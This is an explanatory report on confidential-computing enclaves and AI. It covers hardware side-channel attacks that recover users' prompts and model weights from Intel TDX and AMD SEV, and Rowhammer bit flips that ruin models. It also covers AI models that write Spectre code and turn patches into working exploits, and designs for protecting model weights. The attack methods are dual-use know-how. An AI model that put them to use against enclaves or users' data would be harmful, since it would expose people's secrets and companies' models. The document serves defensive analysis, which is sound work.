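| An update | PLATYPUS, BadRAM, StackWarp, AMD's microcode check | Stolen data stays stolen, and verifiers must refuse machines without the update |
| An update and new keys | Foreshadow, Downfall, Plundervolt, ÆPIC Leak | Secrets that victims already sent to forged enclaves stay exposed |
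| A different chip | VoltPillager, the voltage attack on AMD's Secure Processor, the Milan and Gemini Lake extractions, WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail, DDRop | The weakness lasts as long as the chip is in use |

Some breaks do not fit neatly into one class. Foreshadow's flaw remains in older server chips despite the updates and new keys, and *Rain* exploited it again in 2026. A break's class can also change as the hardware ages. According to *Конец эпохи SGX* (Antipov, 2026), Intel's security updates for SGX will end in the early 2030s. After that, even a flaw that new microcode could fix may force customers to replace the machine.

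A lost root secret also weakens repairs for other flaws. AMD has released updates for StackWarp and several other attacks on SEV-SNP, each with a higher version number that customers use to check that a machine has the fixes. Customers can't rely on that number if the operator has extracted the root secret of a Milan chip. Their best response is to refuse all Milan chips, since a secret taken from one can't be used to produce a newer chip's certified key.

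Replacing the chip does not yet help against attacks on memory wiring, because the latest server processors have the same weakness. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) lists SEV-SNP, TDX and the server version of SGX as affected. A lasting repair would need new chips with memory protections like those Intel removed from SGX.

A vendor may fix a flaw even when its threat model excludes the physical attack that exploits it. In December 2025, AMD released updates against an attack that could run unauthorised code on the Secure Processor, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the attack requires physical access and falls outside the threat model.

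New keys help only if the owner knows that someone has stolen the old ones. After TEE.fail, a user named Elod asked on Intel's support forum how to restore trust in a TDX machine whose key had leaked (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*). Elod worried that someone could steal a key from a second-hand processor months or years before its next owner installed it, and asked whether new keys, a physical inspection and a locked enclosure would together be enough. By November 2025, nobody had replied.

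## TDXRay, HyperTheft and what leaks when a model runs in an enclave

Even on a fully repaired machine, an enclave shares caches and memory with the operator's software. Intel and AMD leave most of the resulting side channels out of their threat models, so the developers of the enclave's software have to deal with them. An enclave running an AI model holds the users' prompts, the model's weights and the encryption keys that protect both. Researchers have found some of these secrets much easier to extract than others.

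### Prompts from an encrypted virtual machine

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first splits each prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's number in a table. In Google's Gemma 3 models, "Hello" is number 9,259. Each entry in the table has its own place in memory, so the places the tokeniser reads depend on what the user wrote.

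Suppose a clerk behind frosted glass looks up every word of a confidential letter in a card cabinet. Someone outside can't read the letter or the cards but can see which drawer the clerk opens. If the cabinet is a standard one with a published list of what each drawer holds, the observer can work out the letter from the order in which the clerk opens the drawers.

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, did this to confidential virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. The group, from the University of California San Diego, the CISPA research centre and Google, assumed a hostile operator who controls the hypervisor but attaches nothing to the hardware. TDX lets the hypervisor temporarily block parts of a virtual machine's memory, for example when moving the machine to another server. If the virtual machine tries to use a blocked page, it stops and the hypervisor can identify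 the 4-kilobyte page.

Cache timing lets the hypervisor narrow down the virtual machine's memory accesses to 64-byte blocks without decrypting anything. When the hypervisor tries to read a block, TDX returns only zeros, but the attempt takes measurably longer if the virtual machine has recently used that block.

The researchers first had to find out where the table's entries were, which they did by sending prompts of their own. For Meta's Llama 3.2, which has 128,256 tokens, this took about six hours, and the result stayed valid until the program restarted. After that, they needed to observe each user's prompt only once. They tested 500 questions on each of two models and scored the results as follows:

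similarity = 1 − (single-character corrections needed ÷ length of the longer text)

The average score was 91.5 per cent for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 per cent for Gemma 3, and more than half of the prompts were recovered without errors. A 100-character prompt with six wrong letters would score 94 per cent. The scores were calculated after another language model had picked out the prompts from the raw recordings.

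A second test skipped the clean-up and used prompts containing invented personal details. The attack recovered complete credit card details from 79.2 per cent of the prompts sent to Llama and 93.6 per cent of those sent to Gemma. Tokenising a question during the attack took well under half a second, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

Hornetz and colleagues found that all three generations of Intel server chips they tested were vulnerable. In November 2025 they warned Intel and several companies that rely on confidential computing for AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

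The test setup was simpler than a commercial service. It ran one program, llama.cpp, in a virtual machine with a single processor core, using models with about a billion weights. The size of the model should matter little, because the tokeniser finishes before the model starts. But a server that handles many users' prompts at once would probably be harder to attack, and the group did not test one. The attacker also has to know the model's vocabulary. Many companies build on public models whose vocabularies anyone can download, but the attack as described would not work directly against a model with a secret vocabulary.

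Both models ran entirely on the CPU. Hornetz and colleagues argue that moving the model to a protected GPU would not help, since the tokeniser normally stays on the CPU. The attack exposes users' text but reveals nothing about the weights.

### Intel's reply and the cost of a safer tokeniser

Intel responded in its April 2026 notice *TDXRay* that software inside the enclave can prevent this type of attack by following the company's guidance on side channels. In practice, this means writing programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secret data. Developers of encryption software have done this for years, but tokeniser developers generally have not.

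Hornetz and colleagues tried such a repair by putting Llama's vocabulary into a table that produces indistinguishable patterns of memory access whichever token the program looks up. Lookups became between 52 and 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds. At ten microseconds each, 10,000 lookups would take a tenth of a second, far less than the model takes to answer a short prompt. The group measured this on a desktop processor outside any enclave and left faster methods for long prompts to future work.

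So Intel is right that software can close this leak with tolerable overhead. But only the AI company can make the change, so the user at risk has to trust the company or check the attested program's source code.

Later steps in running a model, after the tokeniser, may also leak information. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that language models produce text one token at a time, with regular memory accesses that an attacker might observe. It reports that nobody has systematically studied what leaks from several of these steps inside enclaves, including the model's use of its stored intermediate results. Hornetz and colleagues think an attacker could adapt their method to read a model's answers as well.

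Intel could help by changing the hardware so that owners of virtual machines can turn off the function that blocks memory pages, which TDX currently doesn't allow. Many virtual machines never move between servers, so their owners could do without this function. A program inside the virtual machine could also watch for the unusual number of interruptions that the attack causes.

### HyperTheft and stand-ins for small models

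Weights are harder to observe than prompts. A neural network usually performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever its weights are, so the memory addresses it accesses reveal little about them. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a different leak. AMD's SEV enclaves encrypt data deterministically, so repeated values produce repeated ciphertext, which the hypervisor could read on the chips of the time.

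The weights themselves do not show up this way, because the program loads them before it starts work and does not write them again. But the network keeps writing intermediate results, which depend on the weights. Although these results are long decimal numbers, they often repeat, because common steps in a network turn many different inputs into the same output. One such step replaces every negative number with zero, so −3.1 and −0.2 both become 0.

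The pattern of repeats is too incomplete to reveal each weight, so Yuan and colleagues aimed for a different set of weights that does the same job. They trained a second neural network on their own models, for which they knew the pattern of repeats and the task. Given a pattern from an unfamiliar model, this network produced weights for a stand-in. The attacker had to know what kind of input the victim's model took, such as chest X-rays, and whether it sorted inputs into categories or predicted a number. The attack required no knowledge of the model's design, no access to its training data and no queries to the model. Training the second network took about seven and a half hours on one consumer graphics card.

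The victims were mostly small image classifiers:

| Task | Accuracy of the original models | Accuracy of the stand-ins | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, two categories | 90–95% | 83–89% | 50% |
| Handwritten digits, two categories | 94–98% | 84–91% | 50% |
| Small photographs, two categories | 90–95% | 77–83% | 50% |
| Photographs, ten categories, single stand-ins | 90–95% | 68–73% | 10% |
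| Photographs, ten categories, vote among 21 versions | 90–95% | 91–94% | 10% |

For two categories, the attacker needed to observe only one run of the victim's model. For ten, the attacker needed at least one run per category and built a separate stand-in for each. Combining the votes of several versions recovered most of the lost accuracy without further observation.

A stand-in could save a competitor much of the cost of training. The researchers also used stand-ins to judge whether a particular image had been in the original model's training set, and were right 57 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

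The evidence has two gaps. For the models that fit completely inside an enclave, Yuan and colleagues simulated the recordings, because the attack tool they wanted did not yet work with the firmware that SEV-SNP required. They also tested a vision transformer, a relative of today's language models, but assumed that only its attention layers were in the enclave. The rest of the model was public, so the stand-in's accuracy of up to 97 per cent came partly from weights the attacker already had.

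AMD has since added ciphertext hiding to newer chips, which stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext. TDX never allowed the hypervisor to read it. Yuan and colleagues point out that a device on the memory wiring can still detect repeated values.

Other attacks have extracted different parts of small models from Intel's SGX. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered the first layer's weights with less than 1 per cent error by observing memory accesses during a step that depends on the data. *DNN Latency Sequencing* recovered the architecture but not the weights.

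### Language models split between an enclave and a GPU

Attacks on large language models have mostly been of a different kind. A phone or laptop has no enclave big enough for such a model, so some designs keep a small part of the model inside the enclave and run the heavy calculations on an unprotected GPU. These designs disguise the weights sent to the GPU, and the enclave reverses the disguise's effect on the results.

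Limiting the computation used for the disguise has made it weak. *Game of Arrows* (2025) found one vulnerability common to the existing lightweight methods. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) attacked designs that save time by reusing a fixed set of secret values prepared in advance.

These results concern weights that the designers deliberately placed outside the enclave. A data centre has less reason to do that, because Nvidia's confidential mode can protect a whole model on the GPU with little loss of speed. None of these attacks extracted the weights of a large language model that was entirely inside an enclave.

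### What outsiders could learn about Nvidia's mode

Gu and colleagues could not settle some basic questions about Nvidia's confidential mode from outside. For example, a talk at an Nvidia conference and the company's patents named different processors on the chip as the source of attestations. The researchers concluded that the discrepancy did not affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted area.

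The researchers could test the firewall between the host and the GPU from outside. The host normally controls a GPU through registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status. They read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main register area. In ordinary mode, about 8 per cent returned a value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or 0.02 per cent. Nvidia has not documented what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether leaving them visible was safe, and they asked the company to explain.

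Gu and colleagues also identified six routes that data takes between the CPU's virtual machine and the GPU. On one, large transfers took longer than small ones, which might let the host estimate how much data was moving. On others, some of the signals that coordinate the work were unencrypted. They found no way to read the content that Nvidia's design encrypts.

The sixth route carries the work of CUDA, Nvidia's standard system for running programs on its GPUs, and therefore most of what an AI model does. Its software is closed, and the researchers marked both its secrecy and its protection against tampering as unknown. They did not try to break the firmware inside the chip or open the GPU package to reach its memory, an attack that Nvidia's threat model excludes.

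Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's confidential mode restricts precise timers and switches off tools that record a program's activity on the GPU, because both could leak information through side channels. But *PAGE404* (2026) found a gap in how a separate Nvidia feature isolates tenants sharing one GPU, on a product that closely links a CPU and a GPU. A program in one partition could recognise the kind of work in another with around 90 per cent accuracy. It could also estimate how many tokens a language model had processed, to within 4.6 on average, though this does not reveal the text's content.

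The most damaging published result against the mode went around the GPU, when the TEE.fail team passed Nvidia's attestation with stolen Intel keys.

### Memory faults that ruin a model

An attacker may also want to damage a model without reading it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows, and accessing some rows rapidly can disturb the charges in neighbouring ones. This effect, called Rowhammer, can change a bit that the attacker has no permission to access.

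In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that an attack called GPUHammer could change bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a graphics card for workstations and servers. Changing a single bit in an image-recognition model cut its accuracy from about 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. One bit can have this effect because, in the common 16-bit format for decimal numbers, changing a particular bit multiplies or divides the number by 65,536. That change turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which is far larger than the values added to it.

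Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which detects and repairs single changed bits. On the A6000 this slows AI models by up to 10 per cent and uses about 6 per cent of the memory. The attack did not target confidential mode, and the researchers saw no changed bits on an A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory.

An attacker who changes bits at random will usually hit a weight that matters little. Yuan and colleagues showed that a stolen stand-in for the model can help find the weights that matter more. When the stand-in had the same architecture as the victim, at least 93 per cent of the weights it marked as critical were also critical in the original. They did not change any bits inside an enclave. A company that uses enclaves to keep its weights secret would worry less about altered weights than about theft, but a regulator who relies on an attested model to behave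 as tested would care about both.

### Full weights and the keys to them

A side channel that reveals an encryption key may not reveal a large model. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, using power analysis on simulated models. With noise-free measurements, their hypothetical attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to find an AES key, but sometimes more than 150,000 to find the exact weights of even a simple network.

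Rounding is one reason. A network adds up long series of products, and in the 16-bit format the numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. If the sum so far is 8, adding a product of 0.001 or 0.003 gives a result that rounds back to 8. The chip does the same thing in both cases, so the attacker can't tell which weight was used. The other reason is that a network discards detail from layer to layer, so the data in its deeper layers varies less from one input to the next, and the attacker has less to compare.

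An approximate copy is much easier to get than an exact one, which fits HyperTheft's results. Even so, the number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the number of layers. An 8-layer network took 5,000 and an 11-layer network took 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. With a realistic amount of noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million. Qaiss and colleagues had small devices such as cameras and drones in mind, and other side channels may behave differently. But leading language models are far larger than anything they tested, and no attack described here has come close to extracting such a model's full weights from an enclave.

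Keys are a much more realistic target. *Telescope* attacked TDX by counting the operations a virtual machine carried out, using a counter readable from the other half of the same processor core. It recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key from an encryption library with less than one bit wrong on average. By combining the counter with a Spectre attack, it also read the virtual machine's memory at 52.6 bits per second. That is close to the speed of Interrupt Injection, but here the memory belonged to an enclave.

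A virtual machine that decrypts a stored model has to hold the key in memory at least while it loads the weights, and an attacker who had located the key could copy it in seconds.

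## AI systems as hardware attackers

Small groups of specialists have found and carried out nearly all the attacks on enclaves. Moghimi needed two weeks to turn the Downfall leak into a working attack, and Gaasedelen had to invent new tools before he could break the Xbox One. If AI systems can do part of this work, more people can attack enclaves, and do so faster.

An attack has up to four stages. The attacker finds a flaw, adapts the attack to the victim's particular chip, sometimes attaches equipment to the machine, and uses the result before the flaw is fixed.

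### Finding a new flaw

Automated searches for processor flaws are older than language models that can program. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the tools. Osiris, from 2021, generates short sequences of instructions and tests whether their timing leaks information. Revizor, from 2022, compares a chip's behaviour with a written rule about what speculative execution may reveal. TREVEX, which found the leak in AMD's division unit, works similarly. None of these tools uses a language model.

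Tools that search processors for leaks cannot test every sequence of instructions. Suppose a processor has 1,000 instructions and a leak appears only when five particular ones follow each other in the right order. There are 1,000⁵, or a million billion, such sequences, and a tool that tried 1,000 a second would need about 32,000 years to test them all. The tool's designers therefore restrict the search to the kinds of sequence they consider promising, so it misses leaks that nobody thought of.

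In *µRL* (2025), Tol, Derya and Sunar used reinforcement learning to search for processor vulnerabilities. Their program chose instructions, received a score based on measurements of the processor, and gradually learned to favour choices that scored well. On two Intel designs, it found new instruction sequences that leaked data through speculative execution. The researchers called these results initial. An attacker would still have to develop such a sequence into an attack that reaches a victim's secrets.

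A language model can also use what people have written about a system, including manuals, research papers and source code. Manufacturers keep the design of a processor's circuits secret, but much of the firmware around them is public, so this material helps more with the firmware. In 2026, models at two companies found a serious flaw in that firmware.

### An 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

Most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware, the modern form of the BIOS, from an open-source project called EDK II. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in the EDK II code that lets a machine start over a network instead of from its own disk, as companies often do when they set up many servers at once. The code miscalculated a length, so an oversized error message could overflow a fixed area of memory. An attacker who could reach the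 machine while it was starting could always crash it, and one who also knew the exact firmware build could run code before the operating system loaded.

The flaw dated from April 2008. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's account, that maintainers had since revised the code four times and that security auditors and automated testing had both missed the flaw. Researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same networking package in January 2024, which was good reason to look closely, but the package had had no designated maintainer since the middle of 2023.

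Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on the company's Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible flaws, discards duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the result. In a laboratory, the team then used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system on a machine even though Secure Boot, which is meant to prevent this, was switched on.

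In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw from the source code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, tests, versions of the fix for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked all of this before sending the fix to the project.

We can't tell from these successes how many other flaws the models overlooked. The firmware security company Eclypsium notes that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, missed Bad Epoll, a Linux kernel flaw that lets an attacker gain extra privileges. Eclypsium adds that a model's reasoning can still lead human researchers to suspicious behaviour, even when the model draws no conclusion from it.

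The EDK II project accepted the fix on 15 October and published an advisory a week later, rating the flaw 9.5 out of 10. Server makers then had to build new firmware for each of their models. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) describes the progress of this work at the beginning of December. HPE had fixed several product lines by mid-November. Supermicro was releasing fixes model by model, and for many older boards only on request. AMD referred customers to their hardware makers. No one had reported a real attack, but exploit code had appeared in three public repositories.

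Anthropic expects critical repairs of this kind to take between six months and more than a year to reach machines in use. That is longer than the typical delay of almost two months that SGX.Fail measured for BIOS updates, but the SGX.Fail figure covers only an update's release, not its installation.

The flaw was in server firmware, outside any enclave. An attacker who takes over that firmware gains roughly the powers of a hostile operator, which confidential virtual machines are designed to withstand. But a confidential virtual machine also has its own start-up firmware, often a version of EDK II called OVMF. If a tenant used an unpatched copy and started the machine over the network, the flaw would be inside the enclave, and the attestation would still be valid. Starting from a disk avoids the problem.

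The double discovery also makes long embargoes, like those for ÆPIC Leak and Downfall, harder to defend. A second company's model found the flaw about four months after the first company's did. According to ThreatRoundup, the project's maintainers now argue that secrecy achieves little when someone else's AI can easily find the same flaw. One case doesn't show how often this will happen, and public source code is easier to search than a finished chip. But two teams reported Foreshadow, a chip flaw, within three weeks of each other without the help of AI or public source code.

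An AI system could also attack attestation without studying any chip, by finding a mathematical weakness in digital signatures. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found cryptographic weaknesses and restricted access to them, and that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*).

### Adapting an attack to another chip

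A published attack rarely works unchanged on a different processor, because the cache layout and timings differ. If one step comes a few instructions too early or too late, the program runs but recovers no data. Specialists have usually adapted attacks to each chip by hand.

In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) had each of three language models write programs for two well-known attacks. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model Qwen3-Coder, both from 2025. One attack was the original form of Spectre, which reads past the end of a list. The other was Prime+Probe, which dates from 2006. The attacker fills part of a shared cache, lets the victim run, and then times access to its own data to see how much the victim has pushed out.

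The models mostly failed when they worked without help. On an AMD chip, GPT-4o wrote a complete Spectre program in two of ten attempts, and the other two models never did. None of the three produced a working Prime+Probe program. Their programs usually compiled and looked plausible, but a necessary part was missing or in the wrong place.

The researchers then compared the failed programs with working ones that experts had annotated. For each part that a model repeatedly got wrong, the system wrote a short document explaining why the part was needed and where it belonged. A human expert had to correct five of the eight Spectre documents written for GPT-4o, one of the six for Qwen3-Coder and none of the five for Claude Sonnet 4.

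In the finished system, one agent writes the program while another runs it on the real chip and looks for the reason if it fails. Both can consult the documents and use tools that measure the chip. For Spectre, ten attempts on each chip gave these results:

| Model | Success on AMD | Success on Intel | Success on ARM | Average cost on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 80% | 100% | $3.01 |
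| GPT-4o | 60% | 60% | 60% | $2.30 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 70% | 70% | 70% | $1.25 |

The average time on AMD was about five to six minutes. The models succeeded in 70 to 80 per cent of attempts on Prime+Probe.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Dipta and colleagues removed some of them and ran Qwen3-Coder on the ARM chip again. A single agent with every measuring tool but no documents failed all ten times. It kept misplacing steps, and when nothing leaked, it often blamed noise or assumed that the chip had a defence. With the documents, the single agent succeeded five times. The full system, with two agents, succeeded seven times, but two agents with the documents and no special measuring tools succeeded only once. The difference between five and seven successes could easily be chance, though chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between none and seven.

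So these models could carry out expert instructions at very low cost but could not supply the expertise themselves. That may no longer be true. Qwen3-Coder came out in July 2025, and models have improved so much since then that its failure is weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do without the documents.

The tests were also easier than a real attack. A Spectre program passed if it recovered half the bytes of a secret that the researchers had placed in a test program. A Prime+Probe program only had to detect that the victim had used the cache, without learning any secret. Neither test involved an enclave. The low cost applies to reproducing an attack whose principle has been public for years, though doing so is still useful to an attacker facing an unfamiliar chip.

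Before adapting an attack, specialists often have to work out how a chip behaves internally, because manufacturers don't publish the details. ProcReverser automates this work, finding, for example, how many return addresses a processor stores or whether its prediction records survive when it switches between programs. These details help determine which forms of Spectre will work.

Lyu and colleagues, from three Chinese universities, divided the work among five agents. One designed the experiment, another reviewed the design, and the others wrote the program, diagnosed failures and interpreted the measurements. All five used GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The researchers tested the system on a commercial processor, the C910, and a simulated one. The system made five independent attempts at each question.

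On the C910, 65 of 80 attempts (81.3 per cent) gave the right answer, as did 83 of 100 on the simulated processor. At least one of the five attempts at each question was right for 15 of the 16 questions about the C910 and all 20 about the simulated processor. This best-of-five score matters less to an attacker, who has no answer key and can't tell which of five conflicting answers is correct. A single agent doing all the work was right in only about 18 per cent of attempts, though it processed roughly a quarter as much text.

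Part of the improvement came from a rule that the agents had to record what each possible explanation predicted before running an experiment, and that a separate program would reject any conclusion for which a measurement was missing. Without this check, the system once concluded that a simulated chip was fetching data in advance because it read data faster in order than at random, but advance fetching was switched off. With the check, the system found that it had skipped a comparison, made it and reached the right answer. The rule raised the score on the C910 from 68.8 to 81.3 per cent.

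The C910's design is public, so the language model might have seen some of the answers in training. A test on a simulated processor makes this less likely to explain the scores. The researchers secretly doubled the number of return addresses the simulated processor could store, from 8 to 16, and the system gave the right number both before and after the change.

The system failed on some questions. In all five attempts, it gave the wrong answer for how far the C910 runs ahead before discarding a mistaken guess. This distance limits what a Spectre attack can do. On another commercial chip, the system answered 23 of 26 questions, but there was no answer key to score them against. All the processors tested use the RISC-V instruction set. The server chips with Intel's and AMD's enclaves use a different instruction set, on which the researchers have not yet tried the system.

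### Working with physical equipment

VoltPillager, TEE.fail and the other attacks on voltage and memory wiring require somebody to open a machine. The scores of uGen and ProcReverser don't measure this kind of physical work, because both systems only sent programs to computers that people had already set up.

A physical attack also involves a lot of work that isn't manual. Once Buhren and Krachenfels's team had prepared an AMD machine, a controller repeated the voltage attack without help. Gaasedelen's search for the right timing on the Xbox One took at least 100,000 restarts. Somebody has to decide where to search next and work out what the failures mean. ProcReverser's agents did similar work through a network connection to a development board.

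An AI system could plausibly run such a search on computer-controlled laboratory equipment. This is an inference from experiments with software, and it may not hold for physical equipment. uGen's agents did badly without good measurements, and a loose or badly placed probe produces poor measurements that may look like a property of the chip.

Help of this kind would reduce the expertise an attacker needs more than it would reduce the cost, since the equipment for an attack like TEE.fail is already cheap. A person with modest manual skills and good advice might now be able to carry out such an attack with less training. An AI attacking from inside its own environment would need a human accomplice to do the manual work.

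### Using a flaw before the repair arrives

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the versions of a program from before and after it was patched, then attack machines that haven't installed the update. This used to require experts, who are scarce. The WannaCry worm of 2017 appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how far Anthropic's models could shorten this period. They gave Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, the source-code changes that repaired 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs from websites. The model had no description of the flaws and no internet access. It triggered 14 of the flaws and turned eight into working attacks that ran code of its choice. The first attack took just under an hour, and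 all eight took about 12 hours. For these flaws, a repaired Firefox typically came out 19 days after the change was published.

The researchers then tested the model on 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Because the source code is secret, the model had to work from the compiled program. It caused crashes with 18 of the flaws and gained complete control of the machine with eight. The full set cost $15,700 to run, or about $2,000 per successful attack. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of them. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model tested with its safeguards off, produced two attacks on Firefox and none on Windows.

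Anthropic was testing its own products, and the tests left out parts of a real attack. The JavaScript engine ran without the rest of the browser, so the model didn't have to escape from the browser too. On Windows, the model started with an account on the machine. A real attacker would also have to reach the victims and avoid detection.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence about Mythos from outside the company that developed it. Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

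Later results make it more credible that AI models, at least newer ones, help find flaws. In *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), Anthropic describes using an unreleased model to develop five attacks, on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The Linux attack runs code on another machine over a network without the user doing anything. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) explains that an unreleased Anthropic model also found the firmware flaw.

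All of this concerns ordinary software, but it affects enclaves in two ways, the first of which is timing. Intel's attestation service was slow to stop trusting machines with the flaws that SGX.Fail exploited, and Asus listed AMD's microcode patch before AMD had disclosed the flaw. If an attack can follow a patch within hours, such delays and leaks become much more dangerous. Comparing old and new versions will not always be so easy, since Intel encrypts its microcode, but changes to open-source firmware and Linux are public.

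An intruder who exploits a flaw in a confidential virtual machine's own operating system, usually Linux, gets inside the enclave. This may be easier than any attack on the processor for an attacker with an AI model that is good at exploiting flaws in Linux.

### How AI helps defenders

Chip makers can use the same methods with better information. Lyu and colleagues mention WhisperFuzz and DejaVuzz, tools that look for leaks using details of a processor's internal design. Outsiders rarely have these details, but the manufacturer has them before it makes the first chip, when it can still fix flaws that no later update could repair. The advantage is smaller for a server chip already in use, because an attacker can also test it and the manufacturer can no longer change the silicon.

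uGen and ProcReverser are meant for defenders. A cloud company could use such systems to check whether a fix works on each type of processor it owns, which until now would have required a specialist for every type. Such checks matter because *Rain* and Interrupt Injection both succeeded against machines with current patches installed.

AI systems can find flaws in software much faster than people are repairing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found with its models to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. It knew of repairs for 629 of the flaws, or about 12 per cent. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have repaired other flaws without Anthropic's knowledge. But many of these projects depend on a few volunteers. Even when a model also writes and tests the repair, as Anthropic's did for EDK II, someone still has to review the change, publish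 it and get it onto machines.

Owners of repaired HPE servers got their EDK II update before anyone reported a real attack. Others are still waiting and can protect themselves by turning off network start-up on machines that don't need it.

If attacks follow patches within hours, a key server has to start refusing machines with old firmware almost immediately. An AI company that relies on this rule needs suppliers who deliver firmware quickly, or enough spare machines of another type.

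## Enclaves in plans to protect model weights

In the main proposal for protecting weights with enclaves, the AI company stores the weights encrypted, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation shows that it is running approved software.

Weights are worth stealing because they cost a lot to produce and little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the thief would be free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise, because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes and most work with the model doesn't require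 direct access to them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking weights. RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop:

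| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND strongly recommends using enclaves for levels 4 and 5 when suitable ones are available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists RAND's three conditions. The enclave must have protections against physical attacks. It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and keep it inside. Its program must be fixed in advance, audited and signed.

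The server enclaves that Intel and AMD sell don't meet the first condition, because both companies exclude interposers from their threat models. According to SecurityWeek, RAND's 2024 report said that the necessary measures, including suitable hardware, could take five years. RAND also judged that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible".

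A later RAND guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is less cautious. It repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks disproved this for the main server enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000.

### The confidential inference design

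Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic worked out the proposal in more detail in June 2025. Their design covers inference (running a trained model) and assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the network, the disks and the rest of the machine.

The program inside the enclave is a general-purpose loader. It fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key by attestation and runs the model. The loader contains no secrets, so the AI company, the cloud company and the users can all inspect its source code. If each can build an identical copy, they can check that the running program matches the code they read. One loader can serve many models and may rarely need to change, which makes it easier to audit.

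The most convenient key server is the cloud company's own key service, but the cloud company can get at the keys. A thief who takes over the AI company's administrator account can also find the encrypted weights in cloud storage, edit one rule about who may decrypt them, and read them without attacking any chip. An AI company that runs its own key server avoids that risk but has to write the code that checks attestations, and a mistake in that code could let a fake enclave through.

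The remaining option is to run the key server inside the enclave, which RAND's condition about keys effectively requires for levels 4 and 5. Nobody can then get the key by editing a rule. But the key's safety depends entirely on the enclave, so an attacker who can read the enclave's memory gets the key as well. Some current enclaves also have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they shut down.

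In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate risks that come with the technology from risks that a careless builder adds. The first group includes flaws in the chips, physical attacks, hardware tampered with before delivery, and stolen attestation keys. They say some of these may fall outside the threat model. They advise installing patches promptly and, at level 5, employing experts to look for unknown flaws.

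Builders can add risks by leaving debugging on or by granting access to the key too widely. They can also forget to withdraw permission from an old version of the loader after someone finds a flaw in it. An attacker could then run the old version, obtain the key with a genuine attestation and exploit the flaw.

Even a perfect inference system doesn't protect copies of the weights held elsewhere. Models are normally trained outside any enclave, so the weights start out unencrypted, and the company may also keep backups. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted weights immediately after training or training inside an enclave, so that even the model's owner never has direct access to them.

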